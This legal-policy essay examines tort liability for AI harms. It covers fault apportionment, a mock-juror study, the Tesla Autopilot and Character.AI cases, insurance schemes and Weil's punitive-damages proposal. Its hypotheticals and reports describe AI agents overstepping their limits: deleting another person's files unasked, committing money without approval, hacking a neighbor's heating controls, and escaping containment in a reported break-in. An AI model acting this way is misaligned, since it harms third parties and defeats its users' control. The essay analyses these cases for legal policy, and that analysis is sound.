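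For product claims, section 4 of the Restatement (Third) treats a product that violates a safety rule as defective with respect to the risk the rule addresses. The EU's new product liability rules similarly presume a defect when a product fails to meet a mandatory safety requirement. The delay to the AI Act therefore prevents victims from using this presumption for high-risk duties that do not apply yet.

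Recall reports can help plaintiffs too. If a Waymo car had injured a road worker in November, the worker's lawyer could have used Waymo's earlier report to show that the company knew its cars sometimes entered construction zones.

Under section 4, a jury can consider a company's compliance with safety rules but can still find its product defective. The Consumer Product Safety Act expressly preserves ordinary injury claims against companies that comply with its standards. Texas gives manufacturers more protection. If a product met a mandatory federal standard covering the risk, Texas courts presume that the manufacturer is not liable. A plaintiff can rebut this presumption by proving that the standard was inadequate or that the company withheld relevant information from the government.

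Treating compliance as only a partial defense makes sense when rules set a minimum, because the regulator may have written the standard years ago or never considered the danger that injured the plaintiff. But a company that obeyed a detailed, recent rule can fairly complain if a jury later demands something different.

Congress went furthest with certain medical devices, such as the heart catheter in *Riegel v. Medtronic*. In 1996 a doctor inserted the catheter into Charles Riegel's badly calcified artery, although the label advised against its use in such arteries, and inflated it beyond its rated pressure. The catheter burst, and Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery. The Supreme Court held 8–1 that federal law blocked claims over the catheter's design and label because the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved both before sale.

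Justice Antonin Scalia pointed out that the FDA spends an average of 1,200 hours on each such approval and weighs a device's benefits against its risks, while a jury sees the injured patient but not the patients the device helped. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg, dissenting, doubted that Congress meant to take away injured patients' claims in a law it passed to make devices safer. Patients can still sue if the company broke the FDA's requirements and state law imposes the same duty.

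The decision does not cover every device the FDA lets companies sell. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Court had allowed design claims over a pacemaker that reached the market through a quicker review, which took about 20 hours and mainly checked whether the pacemaker was similar to an older device. The two cases suggest a reasonable condition for pre-emption, that a regulator must have examined the safety of the design. No American agency does this for chatbots, so a shield like the one in Illinois SB 3444 would not meet that condition.

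### Recalling a model

A developer that hosts its own model can carry out a recall better than almost any manufacturer. In 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission reported that companies had corrected about 6% of the recalled products already in consumers' hands. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o for every ChatGPT user in about a day. But a conformity assessment under the AI Act covers a particular version of a system, and a substantial modification requires a new assessment. A company that changes its model every few weeks may argue with regulators over which changes are substantial.

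Recalls work badly for models that people have downloaded. The AI Act's definition of a recall includes disabling a system. But as Paul Roetzer points out, quoted by Marketing AI Institute, OpenAI could not have rolled back the GPT-4o update if it had released the model's weights, the numbers that determine how a model behaves. A regulator could still usefully order websites to remove the files and businesses to stop using them, but this would not stop someone who had kept a copy and wanted the dangerous version. Most of the useful checks on these models therefore have to happen before release.

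General-purpose models are also difficult to test because they have so many uses. The same chatbot may help with homework and talk to someone about suicide, whereas a crib has one main use and an inspector can measure the gaps between its slats. The AI Act deals with this partly by regulating particular uses, but its high-risk list does not include general conversation or companionship.

Even a test for one known danger can miss a lot. Suppose a developer simulates 10,000 conversations with distressed users and finds no dangerous replies. The true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000 (at 95% confidence). If real users had a million such conversations a week, that would mean up to 300 dangerous replies a week. The test would be even less reliable if the simulated users differed from real ones.

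*Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Uncontemplated Hazards* (2021) favors setting safety rules for autonomous AI in advance because, as Shavell argued, those responsible for harm may be unable to pay for it. That is a good reason to require testing and containment. But nobody can write a specific test for a hazard nobody has thought of, so regulators also need prompt incident reports and the power to act on them, including for incidents like Waymo's in which nobody was hurt.

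## Dividing responsibility among developer, deployer, user and victim

If a company broke a safety rule, that can help show it was careless, but others may have been careless too. Suppose a restaurant owner shares a web server with a neighbor's electronics store. He gives an AI agent the password and asks it to fix his slow website. The server is full, so the agent deletes old files without asking. Most of them belong to the neighbor, who loses $100,000. The neighbor managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups. The restaurant owner never told the agent someone else's files were there. The company that built and ran the agent could easily have made it ask before deleting anything.

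Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) gave this case to mock jurors to study how people divide fault when they may also want to blame the machine.

### How a share of fault becomes money

When several people are at fault, the jury assigns each a percentage of the fault, and state law determines how those percentages affect who bears the loss. Suppose the loss is $100,000, and the jury puts 1% of the fault on the victim, 1% on a rich company and 98% on a user with no money.

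| Rule for a careless victim | Rule for several defendants | Victim collects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Comparative negligence: the victim's share reduces the award | Proportionate liability: each defendant pays only its own share | $1,000 |
| Comparative negligence | Joint and several liability: any defendant at fault can owe the whole award | $99,000 |
| Contributory negligence: a victim with any fault gets nothing | Either | $0 |

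Most states use some form of comparative negligence, though Maryland and a few others keep contributory negligence, which generally bars victims from recovering anything if they were even partly at fault. Under joint and several liability, a company that pays the full damages can try to recover the user's share from the user. The choice between joint and several liability and purely several liability therefore mostly determines who bears the loss when one defendant cannot pay.

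Many states compromise by setting a threshold. In some, a victim with 49% of the fault could recover $51,000 of a $100,000 loss, but a victim with 50% or more recovers nothing. In others, a defendant owes the whole award only if it bears at least 51% of the fault.

### The mock-juror experiment

Nguyen and colleagues recruited 199 Americans online. Each participant judged two of four cases, all with a loss of $100,000. One was the case of the deleted files. In another, a scammer used a fan's fake recordings of an influencer to convince her husband that she had been kidnapped. In the third, a man with kidney disease followed a friend's partly AI-written diet advice. In the fourth, an editor uploaded a friend's unpublished novel to an AI system, which later reproduced parts of it for strangers. In every case, one company had both developed and deployed the AI.

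Participants divided the fault three times.

- In the first round, they could assign it to the victim, the company, the user and the AI system itself.
- In the second, they learned that an AI system is not a legal person and cannot bear fault, so they had to divide the fault among the other three.
- In the third, they learned how the law would turn their percentages into money, and a calculator showed the result as they typed.

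Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks on both cases, 69 (36%) assigned the AI some fault at least once. They blamed it much more often in the cases of the deleted files and the leaked novel than in the other two, where the company had not contributed to the harm. One participant assigned 65% of the fault to the agent that deleted the files and no separate blame to its developer, which had not been "directly involved in the deletion". Participants who saw everyday AI systems as having minds were barely more likely to blame the AI.

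In the case of the leaked novel, three participants started by assigning 10% of the responsibility to the victim, 40% to the company, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI, but they handled the AI's 15% differently. The last two columns show what the victim could collect under comparative negligence if the user had no money.

| What the participant did | Victim | Company | User | Proportionate liability | Joint and several liability |
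| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gave the AI's whole share to the company | 10% | 55% | 35% | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| Spread it in proportion to the other shares | 12% | 47% | 41% | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| Shifted blame to the victim and the user | 25% | 30% | 45% | $30,000 | $75,000 |

Nguyen and colleagues call this shift "blame leakage". Assuming the company should absorb the AI's entire share, blame leaked to the victim, the user or both in 71 of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI (73%). Assuming it is acceptable to spread that share in proportion, blame leaked in 26 of 95 answers (27%).

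The lower figure is safer because the higher one assumes that the company should take all of the AI's blame, which lawyers dispute. Even the lower figure may partly reflect ordinary changes of mind, since no comparison group divided the fault a second time with the AI still on the list. But a quarter is a lot if it means that victims lose money because the law removed the AI from the jury's list.

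The third round tested whether jurors would adjust their findings to get the victim paid, and they rarely did. Among participants who learned about a rule with a sudden cutoff, 10 of 258 answers crossed it, compared with 3 of 131 among those who learned only the gradual rules. Participants had cleared the company completely in 58 answers before learning about joint and several liability, and they changed only two of those afterwards.

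Those whose percentages crossed a cutoff seldom mentioned money. One lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49%, just enough for the victim to receive a payment, and gave almost the same explanation as before. Another raised the company's share from 10% to 51% after assuming that the company had promised to keep the manuscript safe, though nothing in the case suggested this.

Real jurors might behave differently. The participants all had college degrees and experience with online studies. They read one paragraph per case, heard no lawyers or witnesses, and did not deliberate. The groups were also small. For the rule with a 51% threshold, the results are compatible with anything from a slight shift against victims to a shift of 15 percentage points in their favor. A judge might also have kept some of these cases from a jury, because most of the losses were purely financial.

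### Making careless companies and users answer for each other

Nguyen and colleagues propose joint and several liability when two or more parties carelessly deploy or use generative AI and unintentionally cause a single harm that a court cannot divide. Defendants in Nevada and Oregon generally pay only their own shares of damages, but both states already impose joint and several liability for some toxic spills.

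As the table above shows, blame shifted to a user who cannot pay would no longer reduce what the victim receives, because the company would have to cover that share. Blame shifted to the victim would still reduce the award, and in 23 of the 97 answers blame shifted only to the victim. A clear instruction that the company is responsible for whatever its system did might help those victims more.

The proposal would also apply to users. If a small AI company went bankrupt, a restaurant owner with some savings could owe the company's share as well as his own. Nguyen and colleagues concede that the rule could burden smaller AI companies and slow innovation, but think better incentives for safety would justify these drawbacks.

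Some states instead divide a bankrupt defendant's share among everyone else at fault, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. Under that rule, the company in the first row of the table would owe about $84,600. This seems fairer than making a company with 1% of the fault pay for nearly everything, and it still leaves the company with most of the risk that the user can't pay.

### Benavides v. Tesla

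On April 25, 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance system. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and badly injured Dillon Angulo.

In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33% responsible for a fatal crash and the driver, McGee, 67% responsible, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs, whose losses the jury valued at about $129 million. Because Florida has largely abolished joint and several liability, Tesla owed only its share of those losses, about $42.6 million, plus $200 million in punitive damages.

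The plaintiffs argued that the car should have prevented drivers from using Autopilot on that kind of road, watched the driver with a camera, and braked for hazards outside its lane. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Amicus Brief Benavides v. Tesla Inc. Eleventh Circuit* (2026), business groups supporting Tesla's appeal reply that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash. McGee was pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's safety features. The groups add that more automatic braking would have caused more sudden stops for nonexistent hazards.

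The point about the accelerator is a serious objection on causation. But it does not rebut the claim about the camera, because a company that sells a system to do part of the driving should expect some drivers to stop paying attention.

The punitive award is harder to defend because of its size. It is almost five times Tesla's share of the compensation but only about one and a half times the victims' whole loss, so its proportionality depends partly on which figure a court uses. The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) stresses instead that the jury held the driver primarily responsible. That objection is weaker, because a company can deserve punishment for its own conduct even if it caused only a third of the harm.

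Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, is suing OpenAI over ChatGPT but has sided with Tesla. Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict* reports that he, with Alabama and Georgia, asked the appeals court to throw out the verdict or cut the punitive award to three times the compensatory damages. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending, and the court does not appear to have ruled since.

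The jurors could not assign any fault to Autopilot itself. If they shared the mock jurors' instincts, some of the 67% of the fault they assigned to McGee may have been blame they would otherwise have placed on Autopilot, but nobody can tell from the verdict.

### Employees, company statements and strict liability

Several legal theories would assign the AI's share of responsibility to a particular company, so that jurors could not shift it to the victim. One is Lior's comparison of AI systems to employees, since even careful employers must pay for torts that their staff commit at work.

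Comparing an AI agent to an employee also affects how courts divide fault. In *Spencer v. Johnson* (2021), a Pennsylvania jury put 19% of the fault for a road accident on an employee and 45% on her employer. The court added the two shares, and because the total of 64% exceeded the state's 60% threshold, the employer was liable for the whole award. If an AI agent counted as an employee, a court could add its share to the company's in the same way. Nguyen and colleagues point out that this would also stop a company from reducing its liability by replacing staff with software.

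An AI agent may appear to have two employers, since the user gives it tasks while the developer or deployer controls how it works. An employer is liable only if the employee committed a tort, so a court would also have to decide what counts as carelessness by a machine. Mihailis Diamantis, a law professor at the University of Iowa, suggests comparing the harm an AI causes at a task with the weighted average for all the people and AI systems that do it. This is a sensible measure for driving, which has good accident statistics, but a poor one for tasks that nobody did before.

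A simpler theory for customer-service chatbots is that their words are the company's own. In 2022, Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares for travel after his grandmother's death. The chatbot wrote that passengers could claim the discount within 90 days of buying a ticket, but it linked to the airline's actual policy, which did not allow claims after travel. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia found that the airline had negligently misled Moffatt and ordered it to pay him about 812 Canadian dollars, including interest and fees.

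Air Canada had in effect argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. It also saw no reason for a customer to check one part of the site against another, so Moffatt bore none of the blame. The ruling does not bind other courts, but its reasoning is persuasive. It would not help the owner of the electronics store, who lost his files through an agent's actions, because the ruling concerned a customer who relied on a company's statement.

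David Vladeck, a law professor at Georgetown, proposed strict liability in 2014 for fully autonomous machines that injure someone when nobody can trace the accident to a human mistake. He thought ordinary product liability was adequate for other cases. Courts could also treat the companies behind such a machine as a common enterprise and hold them jointly liable, so the victim would not have to work out whose component failed. This approach protects victims well but gives less guidance when a user's bad instructions contributed to the harm.

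### Looking at who planned what

Yao would have courts decide such cases from the interaction log, which records the user's instructions and the agent's steps. The court would identify the step that caused the harm and ask whether it served the user's goal, whether the agent had permission to take it, and whether it was risky enough to require confirmation.

- The user controls every step: The AI is an ordinary tool, so the usual rules on careless users and defective products apply.
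- The user sets a goal and the agent chooses the means: The user resembles someone who hires an independent contractor, and is generally not liable for means that they neither controlled nor approved. The company may be liable if it let the agent take a risky step without asking.
- The AI gives advice and a person acts on it: A professional has to check the advice, but the developer may share liability if it presented guesses as established facts.
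- The agent pursues a goal of its own: The user is not liable. The developer is strictly liable for a design that allowed the agent to drift.

In one of Yao's examples, Sebastian Heyneman asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, it agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He eventually paid nearly 4,000 euros to attend. The sponsorship was a means to his goal, but he had never approved it. Yao would therefore place responsibility first on the companies that let the agent promise money without a spending limit or a confirmation. Heyneman would share the fault if he had knowingly let the agent make payments without restriction.

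Deleting the files fits the same pattern, because it freed up space to fix the website, was irreversible and affected someone else. Yao's approach would put much of the responsibility on the company. The mock jurors assigned the store owner an average of 41% of the responsibility once they could no longer blame the AI.

Yao asks good questions, but the old doctrines do not really settle them. Someone who hires an independent contractor often escapes liability because the victim can sue the contractor. A victim cannot sue an AI agent, so holding its developer liable instead is a policy choice that the analogy alone cannot justify. The rule for an agent that pursues its own goal is even further from its source. An employer is normally not liable when an employee abandons the job for some private purpose, which lawyers call a frolic. If the developer is the employer, the analogy suggests that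 it should not be liable.

The approach also depends on logs that the company usually controls. Yao would let courts hold missing or unreliable logs against whoever was responsible for keeping them, which should discourage companies from losing them. Confirmation requests may work less well because, as Yao acknowledges, people who see dozens a day may approve them without reading.

### Whether existing law is enough

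Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, thinks courts can manage without new rules. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), he compares laws written for AI to early elevator laws, such as one in Minnesota that required licensed attendants only in cities of more than 50,000 people. He argues that such laws soon become outdated and that large companies are well placed to influence them.

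General tort law already has several ways to handle an accident that nobody can explain. A court can leave the loss with the victim, who may have insurance. It can also infer carelessness from the accident itself or extend strict liability. In 2013, a federal judge let claims over suddenly accelerating Toyotas proceed even though the plaintiffs' expert could not identify the exact software bug.

Dickinson is right that judges have the tools to decide these cases. But a company or a victim cannot tell from a list of options which one a court will choose, and it could take years of lawsuits to find out. His argument is weakest on apportionment, because legislatures have already replaced much of the old common law there. Where a statute has abolished joint and several liability, as in Florida, a judge cannot simply bring it back for AI.

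In May 2026, Colorado replaced its earlier AI Act with a narrow statute that takes effect on January 1, 2027. It covers discrimination suits over important decisions that an automated system materially influenced. According to Nguyen and colleagues, it divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. If an employer rejected applicants because of a biased screening tool, for example, a court would compare the developer's mistakes in building the tool with the employer's in using it. This is fair between the two companies, but it does not automatically assign the deployer any blame that jurors would have put on the AI. The statute also does not help people who suffer other kinds of harm, such as someone whose files an agent deleted.

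### Agents built on freely released weights

Dividing responsibility is harder when no company runs the agent. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights. A hobbyist retrains the model to refuse fewer requests and posts the new version online. A user then runs it as an agent at home and tells it to find spare computing power. The agent breaks into a neighbor's heating controls and shuts them off, and the pipes freeze and burst, causing $100,000 of damage.

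The user is the obvious first defendant because they chose the agent and gave it internet access. They are also the closest equivalent to an animal's keeper. The hobbyist removed safeguards that might have stopped the break-in. But the user may have no money and the hobbyist may be anonymous, so the neighbor will want to sue the developer.

The developer can compare itself to the supplier of a sound component, since it had no part in retraining the model or setting up the agent, and no control over the downloaded copy. The neighbor can answer that the developer should have expected this, because people often strip the safeguards from downloaded models. The neighbor's best negligence claim is therefore against the decision to release the weights. That claim would depend on whether the developer tested what the model could do without its safeguards, and whether the results made the release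 unreasonable.

A claim for defective design is harder. The neighbor would have to propose a safer alternative design, and if retraining can remove any safeguard, the only effective alternative may be to keep the model on the developer's own servers. A court might see that as a different product.

Contracts and logs also help less here. Nguyen and colleagues left the split between developer and deployer out of their experiment because two companies can usually settle it by contract. But people who download a free model do not negotiate with its developer, and a disclaimer in the license does not bind a neighbor who never agreed to it. The user keeps any logs and can delete them. A court could hold the deletion against the user, but that would not produce money to compensate the victim.

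Suppose a jury put 60% of the fault on the user, 30% on the hobbyist and 10% on the developer, and only the developer could pay. The neighbor would collect $10,000 under proportionate liability and $100,000 under joint and several liability. Joint and several liability would compensate the neighbor, but it would make publishing weights very risky, even for a slightly careless developer. That would also hurt researchers and small businesses that rely on free models.

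Proportionate liability therefore seems reasonable for most open models. The case for making the developer pay the whole award is much stronger if it published the weights after its own tests had shown that the model could cause severe harm with its safeguards removed.

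## Harms too large for the responsible company to pay

Joint and several liability helps a victim only if at least one defendant can pay. A defendant that cannot pay the damages a court would award is judgment-proof. Every company is judgment-proof for a large enough accident, because its shareholders normally lose only what they invested. If a company with $1 billion causes $10 billion of damage, at least $9 billion of its victims' losses will go uncompensated.

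### How limited assets weaken the incentive to take care

The shortfall can also make the company less careful beforehand. In Shavell's example, an accident costs the victim 100, and the chance of one is 15% if the injurer takes no care and 10% if it takes moderate care, which costs 3. An injurer that owns less than 100 can lose only what it has, so its expected costs from accidents are lower and it saves less by taking care.

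| Injurer's assets | No care, under either rule | Moderate care under strict liability | Moderate care under negligence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 15 | 13 | 3 |
| 50 | 7.5 | 8 | 3 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 4 | 3 |

An injurer with assets of 50 takes no care under strict liability, because its expected cost is 7.5 without care and 8 with moderate care. Under negligence it takes moderate care, because that costs 3, less than the 7.5 it would expect to pay without care. An injurer with assets of 10 takes no care under either rule. In this example, strict liability stops encouraging care once assets fall below 60, while negligence encourages it until they fall below 20.

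Strict liability may make an AI developer with little money less careful than negligence would, unless the law also requires insurance. This is a problem for people who want strict liability. Negligence has this advantage only if a court can tell what moderate care was.

Google could pay for almost any accident that has happened so far. But victims of a catastrophe might collect much less than a developer's market value, because much of that value is expected profit, which the catastrophe would wipe out. Van der Merwe and colleagues add that judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because "enormous" or "indeterminate" liability seems unfair. A company might then avoid paying some damages that it could afford.

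### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Character Technologies, the company Megan Garcia sued over her son's death, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026. Investors had valued it at $1 billion in 2023. In its filing, it listed between $50 million and $100 million in assets, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026).

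An AI company can become unable to pay damages without losing a lawsuit. Character.AI blamed its bankruptcy on high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", in a filing quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The company spent about $10 million a month on computing power in 2025, while its revenue never exceeded $5.3 million a month.

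The families who sued early did better than later ones probably will. Character.AI agreed to settle five cases, including Garcia's, in January 2026. Google, which could certainly pay, settled too. In 2024 it had rehired Character.AI's founders and licensed some of the company's technology in a $2.7 billion deal (Fortune, 2026). *Character.AI & Google Move to Settle Teen Chatbot Harm Lawsuits* (Levine, 2026) reports that the settlement terms are confidential and that more families sued afterwards.

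A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses lawsuits against the company. Anyone with an unpaid injury claim becomes an unsecured creditor. Secured lenders and the lawyers running the bankruptcy get paid first, and unsecured creditors share whatever is left.

Character.AI may not have much money left to pay damages. In an auction in early December, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition won the company's platform with a bid of over $32 million, and Disney bid $20 million for a license to some of its technology and for certain legal claims, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). Only $24.7 million of the larger bid is cash (The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026)). The two bids would therefore bring in less than $45 million in cash, and the company owed more than $50 million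 when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.

Injured users probably can't recover damages from the new owner either. The company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) asks to sell the assets "free and clear" of all claims. *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the buyer's November contract also required a court finding that the buyer has no liability for "any user interactions" before the sale closes. Such terms protect the other creditors, because a buyer who inherited the lawsuits would pay less for the assets. But the chatbot would keep operating under a new owner while the people it allegedly hurt claimed against what remained of the old company.

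The bankruptcy judge was due to consider the sales on December 7 and 8. Nobody yet knows what the remaining claimants will receive. They may have the best chance of recovering money from Google, the founders or an insurer. Even if Google were liable, in a state like Florida it would owe only its own share of the damages.

### Weil's proposal: charging for the catastrophe in advance

After a catastrophe, a court could take everything the developer owned and still not compensate most victims. Gabriel Weil writes in the magazine Noema that the part of the risk nobody could pay for is uninsurable.

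Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of harms too large to compensate in cases where the actual harm is small enough to compensate. If an AI system injured someone in a way that could easily have been far worse, the developer would pay for the injury, plus punitive damages that reflect the catastrophe it risked. Courts normally award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, so this would be a big change.

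In an example with invented numbers, a developer and its insurers can pay up to $2 billion. Each year, the way the developer tests its agents creates a 10% chance of a break-in that costs another company $5 million, and a 0.1% chance of a disaster that costs $12 billion. The $10 billion of disaster costs above the $2 billion limit is uninsurable. The break-in is 100 times as likely as the disaster, so the developer would owe an extra $10 billion ÷ 100 = $100 million in each break-in case.

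| | Break-ins, per year | Disasters, per year | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected harm to everyone | $0.5 million | $12 million | $12.5 million |
| What the developer expects to pay under strict liability | $0.5 million | $2 million | $2.5 million |
| What it expects to pay with Weil's damages | $10.5 million | $2 million | $12.5 million |

If better containment cost $6 million a year and prevented both kinds of accident, it would be worth buying, because it would prevent $12.5 million of expected harm. Ordinary strict liability would give the developer no financial reason to buy it, since the developer would save only $2.5 million, but adding the extra damages would make the savings exceed the cost.

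The developer could also game the formula, perhaps by blocking the one kind of break-in that leads to lawsuits while leaving its agents just as dangerous in other ways. Weil concedes this in a comment on *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*. He would give heavy weight to how much precautions against the smaller harm would also reduce the uninsurable one. A break-in by an escaped agent would then carry large extra damages, because containment prevents both the break-in and the uninsurable harm, while a chatbot's libel of a mayor would carry little or nothing extra.

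### Objections to the proposal

The ratio of 100 is difficult to establish, because no such disaster has happened and there are no accident statistics to draw on. The extra damages would be $10 million if a jury thought break-ins were 1,000 times as likely as disasters, but $1 billion if it thought they were only ten times as likely.

Supporters can reply that a regulator deciding how much containment to require must make much the same guess, and that current law in effect treats the uninsurable risk as zero. That seems to me a good reason to use some number, but a poor reason to let juries choose it, since they would choose a different one in every case. An expert agency could publish estimates for courts to use.

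The Constitution is a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court threw out $145 million in punitive damages on top of $1 million in compensation, and said that few awards of ten or more times the compensation would be valid. The extra damages in the example above are 20 times the compensation. The Court also held in *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) that a jury cannot punish a company for harming people who are not part of the lawsuit, and nearly all the victims of Weil's catastrophe would be outside it.

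The best precedent on the other side is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993). The Supreme Court upheld $10 million in punitive damages, although the actual loss was only $19,000, partly because TXO's scheme could have cost Alliance millions. But that larger loss would have fallen on Alliance itself, not on people outside the lawsuit.

A legislature might avoid some of these limits by making the extra sum a civil penalty payable to the state. This would also stop a company that lost $5 million from collecting $105 million. The penalty would still have to satisfy the constitutional ban on excessive fines.

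Another objection is that the damages would discourage useful research. If a model helps to find a new drug, patients and rival companies benefit too, so a developer that pays for all the harm but earns only part of the benefit may do too little research. Heavy damages also give companies a reason to hide near misses, which is a real concern because California already accuses OpenAI of keeping most of its testing incidents from the public.

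The proposal also does nothing about a catastrophe that comes without a smaller accident first, because courts would have no earlier case in which to award the extra damages. It also fails if the developer cannot pay even those damages. Character.AI, with at most $100 million in assets, could barely have paid one award of the size in the example.

According to Harvard College (2026), Weil therefore also wants compulsory insurance, and the required amount would rise with a model's potentially dangerous capabilities. California and New York don't let insurers cover punitive damages, so those states would have to change their rules.

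Van der Merwe and colleagues prefer regulation. In reply, Weil (2024) argues in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability "directly addresses the core policy problem". The two positions may be closer than they look, because Weil's plan would probably also need a fair amount of regulation, namely a statute, official risk estimates and checks that developers had bought enough insurance.

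### Compulsory insurance for drivers

Most drivers could not pay for the worst injuries they might cause. Britain has required drivers to carry insurance for injuries to others since 1930, and nearly every American state now has a similar rule. The insurer pays the victim and charges bad drivers more, which restores some of the incentive to drive carefully that people lose when they have too little money to pay damages.

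How well compulsory motor insurance works depends on the amount of cover. British policies must cover injuries to other people without limit. California requires only $30,000 per injured person, even after an increase in 2025, and that would cover little of the cost of treating a broken spine. About one American driver in seven has no insurance. In Britain, victims of uninsured or unidentified drivers can claim from the Motor Insurers' Bureau, which all motor insurers must fund. A similar fund for AI could compensate people injured by an AI agent whose owner nobody can find.

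Britain has already adapted its system to self-driving cars. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself, the insurer pays the victim, who doesn't have to sue a software company. The insurer can then try to recover the money from the manufacturer.

Motor insurers can predict their costs because crashes are frequent, limited in size and mostly unrelated to one another. AI accidents may have none of these features. A flaw in one widely used model could lead to thousands of claims in the same week, and an insurer that covered many of the model's users would have to pay many of those claims at once.

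### The nuclear industry's shared insurance

In the 1950s, American power companies would not build nuclear plants because they could not buy enough insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which it has since extended through 2065. The Act now provides compensation for accidents in two layers.

- Insurance for each site: the operator must buy $500 million of private cover.
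- A shared pool: if an accident costs more than that, the operators of all the country's large reactors contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, at no more than about $25 million a year.

With about 95 reactors, this comes to roughly $16 billion. Liability is capped at that amount, and Congress has promised only to consider what else to do for the victims. In return for the cap, operators give up the right to argue, after a serious enough accident, that they were careful.

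The system has never had to cover a very large accident. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. The pool gives each operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants, and the industry set up its own inspection body in 1979.

AI developers could form such a pool, but there are far fewer of them. If five had to provide $16 billion, each would owe $3.2 billion, about 20 times the contribution for a reactor. A small AI company could not afford that. The pool might also fail if a flaw or an attack affected several developers at once.

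The cap is the most controversial part. It creates the judgment-proof problem by law, because liability gives an operator no more reason to prevent a $100 billion accident than a $16 billion one. Without a cap, however, an operator may still be unable to pay. Japan sets no limit on a nuclear operator's liability, and the owner of the Fukushima plant still needed government financing for compensation that has exceeded 10 trillion yen.

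Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, questions whether public money should cover private AI risks in the same way. Vaccination and renewable energy benefit everyone, which helps to justify paying for their accidents publicly, but the case for many AI products is less clear. Tran also notes that private insurance works best when victims are easy to identify and losses are easy to measure. A wiped database fits those conditions much better than a financial crash or the slow spread of false information does, so a nuclear-style pool would suit some AI disasters but be useless for others.

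### What insurers exclude and offer for AI

Insurers have started to limit their exposure to AI claims. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to add standard wording from Verisk, a company that drafts policy forms, under which a business's general liability policy doesn't cover injuries and damage arising from generative AI. In late 2025, W.R. Berkley introduced a broader "absolute" exclusion for certain policies, which removes coverage for almost any use of AI. A shop that relies on an AI agent may not notice such a clause until someone sues.

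Other insurers do cover AI risks. Munich Re has sold cover for AI systems that perform worse than promised since 2018, and in 2025 a startup called Armilla began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for legal claims over AI errors. Tran says major insurers are testing policies for losses from chatbots' false statements. These risks are manageable, but the $10 billion loss in the example is far larger than the cover OpenAI reportedly had for its AI risks in 2025, which was up to $300 million, or 3% of that loss.

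If a legislature made insurance compulsory today, insurers might not sell enough of it, which could amount to a ban on developing the most capable models. Some people would welcome a ban, but a legislature should choose it openly. A more cautious law could start by requiring only as much coverage as insurers are willing to provide, then raise the requirement as they learn more about the risks.

### Bills in Congress

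Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced the AI LEAD Act in September 2025. It would classify AI systems as products under federal law and let people sue developers over unreasonable designs, inadequate warnings, broken promises and unreasonably dangerous defects. A deployer could also be liable if it substantially changed a system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use their terms of service to escape liability, and states could keep stronger protections.

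The bill would defeat OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is not a product. Its definition of harm includes financial loss, damage to reputation and mental distress, so it could also let people sue who are now barred by the rule on pure economic loss. But it would not require developers to buy insurance, so a family with a valid claim against a bankrupt company would still go unpaid. The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee, and neither chamber appears to have passed it.

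On September 30, 2026, two months after the break-in at Hugging Face came to light, senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of advanced AI models. They argued that liability would give companies more reason to prevent attacks by rogue agents, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*. Congress does not appear to have enacted such a law by early December.

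Criminal liability could help with the judgment-proof problem, because an executive can go to prison however little money the company has. But prosecutors usually have to prove that a person knew about the danger or recklessly ignored it. That would be hard to prove in a case like the July break-in, where nobody told the models to attack, but easier if an executive had read reports of earlier escapes and let the tests continue unchanged.
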